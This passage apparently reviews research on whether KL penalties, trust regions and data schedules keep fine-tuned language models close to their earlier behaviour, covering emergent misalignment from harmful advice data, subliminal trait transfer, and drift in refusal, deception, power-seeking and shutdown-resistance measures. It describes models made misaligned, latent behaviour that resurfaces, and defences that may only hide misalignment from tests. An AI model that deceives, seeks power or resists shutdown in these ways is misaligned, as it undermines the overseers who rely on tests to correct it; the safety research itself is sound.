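Published recipes are hard to compare because they differ in many ways. DAPO trained without a KL penalty and the visual-spatial models needed one, but the two projects also used different models, data and tasks. ProRL resets the reference and the optimiser together, so its success doesn't show which reset helped. The visual-spatial project's own comparison of training with and without the penalty is more informative than any comparison between projects.

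CISPO illustrates how much the rest of a recipe can matter. It comes from the 2025 report on MiniMax-M1, a large reasoning model, and has no trust region in Qi and colleagues' sense. Training with it collapsed in their test on the small model and in one of their large runs, but MiniMax's developers had used it to train a model they later released.

Reports on training typically plot reward, entropy, answer length and test scores. These are good evidence of whether a run was stable and whether the model improved at its task, but much weaker evidence of whether the model kept its earlier dispositions. Nearly all the scores in the comparisons above are for mathematics. Qi and colleagues also trained on general instructions, and one of their Qwen3 models won about 81% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of answer quality, after an adjustment for length. A model could do well on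 this test even after losing some of its earlier dispositions.

Entropy could stay the same even if a model's behaviour reversed completely. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.056 for that choice, and so does a model that complies 99 times in 100. The KL divergence between them is 4.5, so the change would show up in a plot of the distance from the starting model, but only if that distance was measured on prompts that included such requests, which a training set of maths problems does not.

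## Fine-tuning experiments: does a stronger KL penalty preserve earlier behaviour?

In two recent sets of fine-tuning experiments, a stronger KL penalty kept language models closer to their original behaviour. It preserved both good and bad behaviour, and sometimes stopped the model from learning the new task. Neither set varied how fast the training data changed, so they test the spring-like pull towards a reference model but not rate-induced tipping.

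### Harmful examples and the spread of misalignment

The legal-advice experiment was one of four by Kaczér and colleagues. The other three used subtly harmful medical advice, harmful security advice, and Python code with hidden vulnerabilities. In each, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples, with and without a KL penalty of weight 0.1. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. GPT-4o-mini then scored the model's answers to the 24 general questions and to 30 unseen questions from the training data's field. The cut-offs for alignment and coherence were the ones given earlier.

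| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misalignment on general questions in all four cases, but between 31% and 62% on questions from the training field. The larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave similar results. Its misalignment on general questions reached 41% for legal and security advice without the penalty, and was at most 6% on any dataset with it.

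Each of these scores comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues report the legal result with the KL penalty twice, as 2.21% in their main comparison and 2.96% in their test of different penalty weights. Differences of less than a percentage point may therefore be noise, but the drop from 25% is far too large to be noise.

The weight of 0.1 was a compromise, as the results for other weights show.

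| Penalty weight | Legal, general questions | Legal, same field | Code, general questions | Code, same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.29% | 22.73% | 4.01% | 51.60% |
| 0.01 | 23.50% | 22.10% | 1.08% | 52.50% |
| 0.03 | 18.38% | 19.57% | 0.54% | 50.23% |
| 0.1 | 2.96% | 9.20% | 0.38% | 25.69% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.63% | 0.04% | 7.46% |
| 1.0 | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 5.68% |

For code, a KL weight of 0.03 removed about 87% of the general misalignment while the model still learned to write insecure code. For legal advice, any weight large enough to remove most of the general misalignment also stopped the model from learning much of what the examples taught.

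The general misalignment may be easier to prevent because it is a side effect. The examples directly train the model to give harmful legal advice, but none of them contains a bad answer to a general question. A fairly weak KL penalty could be enough to stop the misalignment from spreading, even though it can't stop the model from learning to give harmful legal advice.

Adding training data can also help preserve a model's behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues tried adding 5% more training examples, with good answers to harmless requests. They chose answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. For the 7B model, this left less general misalignment than the KL penalty on all four datasets, and the model still learned the harmful tasks almost fully. However, it also gave more incoherent answers (15% against 2% after legal training). For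 the 32B model, the KL penalty prevented more misalignment on three of the four datasets.

The result also depends on what the penalty measures. A penalty on changes in the network's internal activity, rather than its output probabilities, had almost no effect on misalignment at any of the five weights the team tried.

### When the penalty blocks learning

A developer who offers fine-tuning to customers needs a penalty that still lets the model learn harmless tasks. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols. If "+" means multiply and "×" means add, for example, then (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of problems with redefined symbols. With the KL penalty it solved 0% to 1%, no better than before training. The penalty did no harm when the symbols kept their usual meanings.

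The model had much less trouble with Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The task was to answer questions about a passage by quoting from it, and the model got none exactly right before training. Fine-tuning raised the share of exact answers to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. Faroese was probably easier because copying a phrase from a passage doesn't conflict with the model's earlier training. The original model strongly favours the usual meaning of "+", so the new answers in that task are extremely improbable under the reference. These results also come from single runs.

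The same conflict appeared in reinforcement learning, this time with three runs per setting. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics with GRPO, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy after training was 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty prevented any improvement.

### Drift during ordinary training

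Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when the examples are harmless. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics and programming problems. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour that had little to do with either task, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery, stereotyping and power-seeking.

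Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions changed these measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, ignoring the direction of the change. Individual changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, and improvements were about as common as declines. Measures of safety, factual accuracy and willingness to accept human control were often among the most affected.

Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty when fine-tuning two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, and varied its weight $\beta$. The average drift fell from 4.68 points with no penalty to 2.29 at $\beta=0.5$. Because the penalty opposes every departure from the reference, it also reduced changes that were improvements. If fine-tuning makes a model more truthful, a strong KL penalty will tend to undo that.

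The six measures of what the researchers call controllability, which include power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, come closest to measuring learned goals. In these tests the model chooses between two written answers, one of which might express a wish for more influence. The choice is evidence of the model's stated preference, but the model could act differently.

The penalty also affected the models internally. For each of seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues compared a network's average activity on two contrasting sets of examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. Supervised fine-tuning often brought the two averages closer, so the network distinguished the concept less sharply. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original value at $\beta=0.05$ and 92% at higher values of $\beta$. Across models and checkpoints, changes in these distances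 correlated with changes in behaviour, most strongly for power-seeking ($|r|=0.95$).

A network can also change its behaviour while its weights hardly move. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic language with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, although every part of the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original weights. The weights that promoted toxic words were still there, but the model had learned to avoid activating them, and Lee and colleagues could easily bring the toxic behaviour back. A model can therefore behave well in tests while keeping an older disposition, and a small change in weights doesn't guarantee that its dispositions stay the same.

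### Looking for a threshold

Two opposing springs are enough to explain how drift depended on $\beta$ in the experiments by Elcock and colleagues. Suppose the training data pull the model's behaviour towards a new position with stiffness $k$, while the penalty pulls it back with stiffness $\beta$. The behaviour then settles at a fraction $k/(k+\beta)$ of the full distance. Choosing $k=0.48$ to match the result at $\beta=0.5$ gives good predictions for the two values in between. (The spring calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the paper.)

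| $\beta$ | Measures that clearly shifted, out of 112 | Average drift, in points | Drift predicted by two springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4.68 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 4.26 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 3.80 | 3.87 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Two springs have a single resting point, with no ridge separating it from another. The average drift therefore gives no reason to think that the original behaviour has a basin with an edge. The average doesn't rule one out either, because it could hide sudden changes in a few of the 112 measures.

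The legal-advice results look more like a threshold. Misalignment on general questions fell from 18.38% to 2.96% as the penalty weight rose from 0.03 to 0.1. However, a gradual change in the answers can also produce a sharp fall in this rate, because an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30. For example, the rate would drop sharply if the penalty raised many answers' scores from 25 to 35.

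Even a real threshold in $\beta$ would be a critical penalty strength, not a critical rate. To look for a critical rate, researchers would have to introduce the same harmful examples at different speeds while keeping the final data mix and everything else the same. These experiments used the new data from the first update.

Finding a basin would take a different experiment. Researchers could train the original model and a misaligned copy on the same data, with the same penalty and reference, until both stopped changing. If they ended up in different places, there would be more than one attractor. The agent in the earlier repeated-choice example, which stayed at 97% after a temporary bug, would fail to return in the same way.

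Kaczér and colleagues call the KL penalty a fragile defence because, according to work they cite by Soligo and colleagues, misalignment spreads again after minimal training without it. One would expect this, because the penalty holds the model near its starting point while it is applied but doesn't create a minimum in the loss that would keep the model there afterwards.

A developer also can't take a safe value of $\beta$ from one project and use it in another. At 0.1, the penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment in the harmful-advice experiments but only 19% of the average drift in the experiments on mathematics and programming. The two sets of experiments used different models, data, training methods and measures.

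### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The other method that reduced drift in Elcock and colleagues' experiments was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check scores each answer. Average drift across the four models was 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for supervised fine-tuning. Only 3 of 60 combinations of model and measure clearly shifted, compared with 18 for supervised fine-tuning. All three shifts were in Llama3.1-8B, which became harder to trick into harmful answers but made up more facts.

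This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement learning runs also had a KL coefficient of 0.005, a lower learning rate and fewer updates. Multiplying the average learning rate by the number of updates roughly estimates how far the weights can move. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning could move them nearly five times as far as reinforcement learning on mathematics and about twice as far on programming. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run.

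In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a reason to expect a real difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it has just written. They argue that, among all the ways of doing a new task well, on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning copies answers from another source, which may be much further from the original model.

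A formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes the argument more precise. Let $z$ be the share of correct answers before training and $\alpha$ the share afterwards. The divergence between the old and new models is then

$$D_{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new})=z\ln\frac{z}{\alpha}+(1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha}+z\,D_{right}+(1-z)\,D_{wrong}.$$

The first two terms depend only on how often the model succeeds. $D_{right}$ is the divergence between the kinds of correct answer the two models write, and $D_{wrong}$ is the same for incorrect answers.

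Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 50% to 90%. This improvement alone gives a divergence of 0.51. Suppose also that the model originally wrote short solutions 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, and the training examples teach it to write long ones 90% of the time. The change of style adds 1.76, more than three times as much as the improvement. A reward for correct answers doesn't favour either style, so ideal reinforcement learning would avoid the extra divergence.

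*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds that, in a simple mathematical model of classification, fitting the style of training examples can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. It can move the boundary between classes, so the model makes mistakes on cases it used to get right. Reinforcement learning avoids this if its gradients are exact and it starts with no preference between styles. Because the model produces a single token and has only one layer of weights, the result shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that it explains forgetting in large networks.

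An experiment that isolated on-policy learning found no such advantage. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) uses distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. Either the student or the teacher can write the practice answers, so the writer can be changed while everything else stays the same. In tests on a number puzzle called Countdown, the student forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison when the teacher wrote the answers. The learning rate had a larger effect, and in one setting lowering it prevented most of the forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. Distillation isn't reinforcement learning, but this result makes the lower learning rate a serious rival explanation for the small drift that Elcock and colleagues measured.

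The link between KL divergence and forgetting is also less consistent than the early results suggested. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measures both in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B after several kinds of fine-tuning. On one dataset, models that had moved further from the original forgot more, but on a dataset of biomedical questions the correlation was often negative. With only six results for each model and task, neither pattern is strong evidence, but *Denser ≠ Better* is right to treat the link as an assumption.

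Part of the problem is which prompts one uses to measure the divergence. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of prompts can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2D_{KL}}$ on those same prompts. With a divergence of 0.02 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 20 percentage points, and a standard inequality tightens this to 10. A divergence measured on the training prompts doesn't limit the change on other prompts. The theorem is also of little use for long answers, which can have larger divergences, because the 20-point bound reaches 100 points at a divergence of 0.5.

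A trust region might limit forgetting if developers measured it on old prompts. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a bound, which it credits to Shenfeld and colleagues, that limits the forgetting in one update to a constant times the KL divergence between the policies before and after it, plus a smaller error term. This makes sense if the model has just finished learning the old task when the update starts, because the slope of the old task's loss is then zero.

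The relationship can't hold with the same constant throughout a long run. In the earlier example of 46 small updates, the model lost about half its refusals even though the divergences of the individual updates added up to almost nothing. Developers need to limit the total distance as well as the size of each update, however closely they watch the old prompts.

### Problems with measuring emergent misalignment

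The 24 general questions that Kaczér and colleagues used are eight questions in three formats each. The eight come from Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, and many later studies use them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several criticisms of this kind of test. The result can depend on the format of the answers, the model that judges them and the cut-off scores. The test can also confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability.

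These problems affect the exact percentages more than the main comparison. Kaczér and colleagues used the same questions, judge and cut-offs with and without the penalty. When they repeated part of the scoring with GPT-4o, some scores changed but the ranking of the methods stayed about the same.

The coherence rule probably makes the KL penalty look slightly less effective than it was, because incoherent answers could not count as misaligned. After legal training without the penalty, 22.67% of the general answers were incoherent, and about 33% of the coherent ones were misaligned. With the penalty, only 2.25% were incoherent, so leaving them out hardly changes the misaligned share.

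The code result is weaker than the others because training on secure code also raised general misalignment, from 0.08% to 1.34%, compared with 4.01% for insecure code. About a third of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning on any kind of code rather than from the vulnerabilities.

A single score also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 400 test items for each. They measured each change as a share of the room left to get worse, so a rise from 20% to 36% counts as 0.2. The score from Betley's eight questions tracked the average change across behaviours well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But when two fine-tuned models had identical scores on those questions, their largest difference on any single behaviour was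 typically 0.28, compared with the 0.07 or so that random variation in the test items would produce.

Low scores can therefore be misleading. After training on insecure code, the models' average score on the eight questions was 0.00, yet discrimination had risen by 0.18. A model trained with a KL penalty might similarly answer almost all the general questions well but have become more deceptive. Domingues and colleagues didn't test KL penalties, so their results don't show whether this happens.

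Their models also varied greatly in how easily they became misaligned. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the fine-tuning method may not have suited the second model's unusual architecture. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Since Kaczér and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models for emergent misalignment, their penalty weight might work differently on other models.

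Some defences may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which models passed the standard tests after certain interventions but behaved badly when a prompt contained certain cues. To check a KL penalty for this problem, researchers would need to test the model on prompts that resemble the harmful training examples in style but ask about something else.

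Flaws in the training data can also mimic the lasting effects expected from a second attractor. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned the model. It looked as though the model had settled in a new basin.

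The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. They also found no consistent link between misalignment and the sudden internal change that earlier work had reported. The experiment covers one model and mainly one dataset, and it did reproduce emergent misalignment. But it removes what would have been fairly direct evidence that a model can settle into a new state and resist being pushed out of it.

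## Experiments on speed and timing: does the path of training matter?

The clear signature of rate-induced tipping is that the same total change in outside conditions leaves the system in different places when applied at different speeds. To look for it in training, researchers would make the same change to the data or the reward at different speeds, then train until the model stopped changing. The language-model experiments described here instead vary the learner's own speed or the timing of a penalty. The closest match to the signature comes from experiments on image classifiers.

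### Learning-rate schedules

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, to see whether any would lead to a different minimum of the loss, where the model had learned the advice but behaved better elsewhere. In some runs, the learning rate rose during a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300, then fell along a cosine curve, with or without restarts. In others, it cycled up and down.

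They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score. The table gives the largest gap in alignment score they found, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Largest gap in alignment | Largest gap in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 standard questions on emergent misalignment | 16.06 | 17.04 |
| 200 general user questions | 4.13 | 4.05 |
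| 320 questions on harmfulness | 1.49 | 2.14 |

No schedule gave meaningfully better behaviour for the same amount of learning. When the team cut the two larger sets down to 24 questions, gaps of 10 to 19 points appeared there too, so they attribute the large gaps to the small number of questions. Training loss predicted misalignment well under every schedule. On the 320 questions, its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84, so lower loss went with worse alignment.

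The gap on the 24 standard questions may still be meaningful, because the models answered each question 100 times and random variation in the answers should move the average by only about a point. The schedules could have changed which questions a model answers badly, or runs could differ this much even with the same schedule. Either effect would average out over hundreds of questions.

These results count against a strong effect of the learner's speed in this setting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. But the experiment is a weak test of rate-induced tipping, because all the financial advice was present from the first step. That kept the loss landscape fixed, and slower training on a fixed landscape mostly follows the same path.

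The findings seem to conflict with *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where a lower learning rate removed most of the misalignment while barely reducing performance on the new task. Both results can be right if training loss keeps falling after the task score has levelled off. A run with a lower learning rate would then fit the data less closely but do the task just as well.

The learner's speed matters more when its steps are large enough to overshoot. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) derives an exact critical learning rate for a simple model of recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Below this rate, the loss fell abruptly after about 1,500 epochs (passes through the data) and the network then hovered near the best solution. Above it, training pushed the network into a region where learning stopped. The objective was fixed throughout, so the critical rate limits the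 size of the learner's steps, not how fast the objective can change.

### Early and late penalties

A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that leave no visible sign in the text, which is called subliminal learning. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues studied this effect in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue number sequences or solve maths problems. They removed any example that mentioned the animal, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. To measure the trait, they asked the new model questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and recorded the probability that its answer began with that animal. They tested five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with three runs per setting.

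Their remedy, which they call liminal training, is a KL penalty toward the original model. The penalty's weight stays at 1 for the first of three epochs, then falls steadily to zero over the other two.

| Average gain, in percentage points | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, after number sequences | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Trait, after maths solutions | 3.32 | 0.85 |
| Maths accuracy | 23.0 | 22.2 |

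The averages for the trait understate how much the models changed, because rises and falls cancel out. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on number sequences, the average gain of 3.4 points includes a rise of 51 points for eagles and a fall of 22 for elephants. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, was 9.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5 with liminal training.

Liminal training worked less well on other models. With it, Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "wolf" still rose from 3% to 23% after maths training, compared with 57% without it. Llama-3-8B gained 27.5 points in maths with liminal training instead of 34.8.

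The most informative test of timing used a different trait. The teacher solved maths problems in French, and the team then asked the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, unrelated questions in English. Before training, the language detector classified 5.5% of the student's answers as French, partly because it makes mistakes, and the student's maths accuracy was 29.3%.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French, averaged over training | Maths accuracy |
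|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Throughout, at a constant weight | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full in the first epoch, then fading (liminal) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Rising from zero throughout | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Final epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Early penalties gave the best combination of English answers and correct maths. In the animal experiments, early penalties also did better than any fixed weight, and late penalties did worse. Stopping training early, usually near the end of the first epoch, didn't prevent the animal traits, so the models must have begun to acquire them by then.

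It is less clear whether the finished models kept the benefit, because the main text reports trait scores averaged over checkpoints from throughout training. The appendix contradicts this by describing the same animal scores as end-of-training values. Even a score from the last checkpoint would give little evidence of how a model behaves without the penalty, since in liminal training the penalty weight drops below 0.1 only in the last 7% of the run.

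If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the French averages allow a partial check. When the penalty applied only in the first epoch, the average was 7.3%, so French could have been at 90% or higher for at most about 2% of the run. That model therefore kept answering in English for nearly all of the two epochs in which it trained on French solutions with no penalty. In the run without any penalty, French passed 90% within the first 100 steps.

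The same arithmetic makes the late penalty look better than its average suggests. That run had no penalty in the first two epochs, so it should have matched ordinary fine-tuning until the third. Its average could then be as low as 39.1% only if French almost disappeared once the penalty began. The late penalty probably brought back English, as a spring would, but it also lowered maths accuracy to 42.0%. The best-supported advantage of early penalties is therefore that the model learns more of the task. The averages don't show that it ends training with less of the trait.

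Comparing two of these schedules comes fairly close to a test for rate-induced tipping. Both lower the penalty's weight from 1 to 0 after the first epoch, one all at once and the other over two epochs. If sudden removal had tipped the model, French should have become much more common than with gradual removal, but the averages were 7.3% for sudden removal and 5.5% for gradual removal. This is some evidence against a large rate effect. However, the model also spent longer without a penalty in the sudden case, and neither run continued until the model stopped changing.

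It is still surprising that English survived after the penalty was removed, because the penalty no longer had any effect. The model may have settled in a separate valley of the loss landscape during the first epoch, or it may already have fitted most of the data by then, leaving only a weak push towards French. Training for many more epochs would help to distinguish these explanations, as would comparing the runs at the same final KL divergence, a comparison that Yanagisawa and colleagues don't report. They also tried to transfer misalignment this way but couldn't reliably, so their evidence concerns preferences and style.

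### Slowing the data

Gradual domain adaptation comes closest to the signature because it slows the change in the data. A classifier first learns from labelled examples, then has to adapt without new labels when the examples change. In self-training, it labels the new examples itself and trains on those labels. This improves it further if most of the labels are right, but entrenches its mistakes if most are wrong.

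Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this on images of handwritten digits and on old high-school portraits. The labelled digits were nearly upright, and the final ones were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. With the portraits, the classifier had to recognise the sitter's gender as styles changed over the decades.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
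|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all the unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training on the images in gradual order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The third row is a control that uses the same images as the fourth, so the order of the images must account for most of the difference between the two rows. For the digits, the team also gave direct self-training as many images to learn from as the gradual method.

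A hypothetical example, not taken from the published experiments, shows why a jump can do lasting damage. Suppose a classifier uses a straight line to separate two groups of points on opposite sides of a centre. If the points rotate around the centre by 120° at once, the old line gives most of them the wrong label. Self-training then settles on a line that separates the groups perfectly but swaps their labels. If the points instead rotate by 10° twelve times, with self-training after each turn, the labels stay correct. Both solutions exist throughout, and the speed of the rotation determines which one the classifier reaches.

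The classifier can also be limited, so that its line turns by at most 5° per round. It can then follow data that turn by 5° per round indefinitely. If the data turn by 15° per round, it falls another 10° behind each time, and on the ninth round the gap passes 90° and the labels swap. A tighter limit would make the classifier fail when the data turn more slowly, just as capping the ball's speed made it fail at a lower speed.

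Kumar and colleagues use both kinds of limit in one of their proofs. The data may turn by at most about 14° per round, which keeps the old classifier close to the right solution. The classifier may turn by at most about 29°, which keeps it from jumping to a distant, bad minimum but always lets it catch up with the data.

The training must also push the learner to change. A classifier's predictions already match the labels it has just produced, so training on those labels alone may hardly change it. In a separate comparison, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy on the digits. Accuracy fell to 45.8% without regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely) and to 44.1% when the classifier trained on its own probabilities instead of definite labels.

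Some gradual changes don't help. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues left the digits at their original angles and replaced 5% of them with fully rotated ones at each of 20 steps. Accuracy was only 33.5%, about the same as with a single jump. The total variation distance between successive datasets was small, but each new digit was still far from anything the classifier could label. Developers of language models would most naturally introduce new data this way, by raising its share a little at a time. However, their data usually come with answers or rewards, so the result may not carry over to language models.

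Slower change isn't always better either. Kumar and colleagues' main theorem applies only if each step moves the examples by less than the classifier's margin, the gap that training aims to leave between the classifier's boundary and the data. When each step is half the margin, the theorem's upper bound on the loss quadruples at every step, and the paper gives cases where the loss does grow exponentially. In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) prove a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. On four datasets, the error first fell and then rose as they divided the same change into more steps. Each round of self-labelling adds some mistakes, and with enough rounds these outweigh the benefit of smaller steps.

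More recent work still relies on small steps. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) assumes that successive datasets are similar enough for stable adaptation. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) list accuracies on rotated digits of 44% to 52% for three methods that adapt directly and 63% to 97% for five gradual methods. Their own method, which is gradual, scores highest. It also uses a frozen copy of the original classifier as an anchor, so a gradual path and a fixed reference can work together.

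These experiments show that the speed and order of the data can determine what a learner ends up doing. They don't test whether goals are preserved, because they only track the meaning of a set of labels. The mechanism also depends on the classifier labelling its own data. Reinforcement learning has a similar feedback loop, but the reward comes from outside the learner and can correct it.

### A direct test

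A decisive experiment would start with a model whose goal researchers had already identified. A CoinRun agent trained with coins in random places would work, provided it still went for the coin when the coin was far from the right-hand end of the level. The researchers could then move a fixed share of the reward from the coin to that end.

The first two runs should change the reward at opposite extremes of speed, one in a single jump and the other very slowly. If the slow run loses the old goal, the goal has probably stopped being stable, and changing the reward at a different speed would not preserve it. If both runs keep the goal, there may be no critical speed, although some systems tip only at intermediate speeds. The search for a critical speed is most promising if the jump loses the goal and the slow change keeps it.

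The full experiment would combine, say, four speeds of change with three trust-region sizes and repeat each combination five times, for 60 runs. Every run would have the same number of updates, so runs in which the reward changes faster would spend longer at the final reward. Another set should use the intermediate rewards in random order, like the pooled images in the digit experiment, to separate the effect of gradual change from that of seeing more varied rewards.

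Varying the two speeds separately matters because the possible explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Effect of changing the reward more slowly | Effect of a smaller trust region |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-induced tipping | The goal survives | The goal is lost at lower speeds of change |
| Overshooting | Little or none | The goal survives |
| The old goal is no longer stable | The loss comes later | The loss comes later |
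| Only total distance matters | None at equal final KL | None at equal final KL |

The first row also gives a numerical prediction. If TRPO's limit is holding the policy back, cutting $\delta$ to a quarter should halve the critical speed, because it halves each step.

After the reward has settled, the researchers should remove the trust region and any KL penalty, give every run the same ordinary optimiser with small steps, and train until behaviour stops changing. If the runs still settle on different behaviour, there is more than one attractor. Restoring the original reward would then show whether the loss is irreversible. Wieczorek and colleagues list irreversible loss as one possible outcome of rate-induced tipping.

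To match runs on final KL divergence, researchers should measure each run's divergence from the original policy in a fixed set of situations, including some outside the training levels. They could save many checkpoints and compare pairs from different runs at equal divergence. But a run that has lost its goal will be further from the original policy, so matching could hide the effect they are looking for. They should therefore report both matched and unmatched comparisons.

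The goal tests should put the coin and the end of the level in different directions and measure skill separately, so that a clumsy agent isn't mistaken for one with a new goal. A language-model version would need hundreds of test questions, because the gaps between schedules shrank a lot on larger sets. It would also need a control group trained on neutral data, because Yanagisawa and colleagues found that preferences drifted even under neutral training, and that initially strong preferences drifted most.

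A pilot using the rotated digits would take little compute. Researchers could add a KL limit to each update, vary how fast the digits rotate, and check whether a tighter limit makes the classifier fail at a lower rotation speed.
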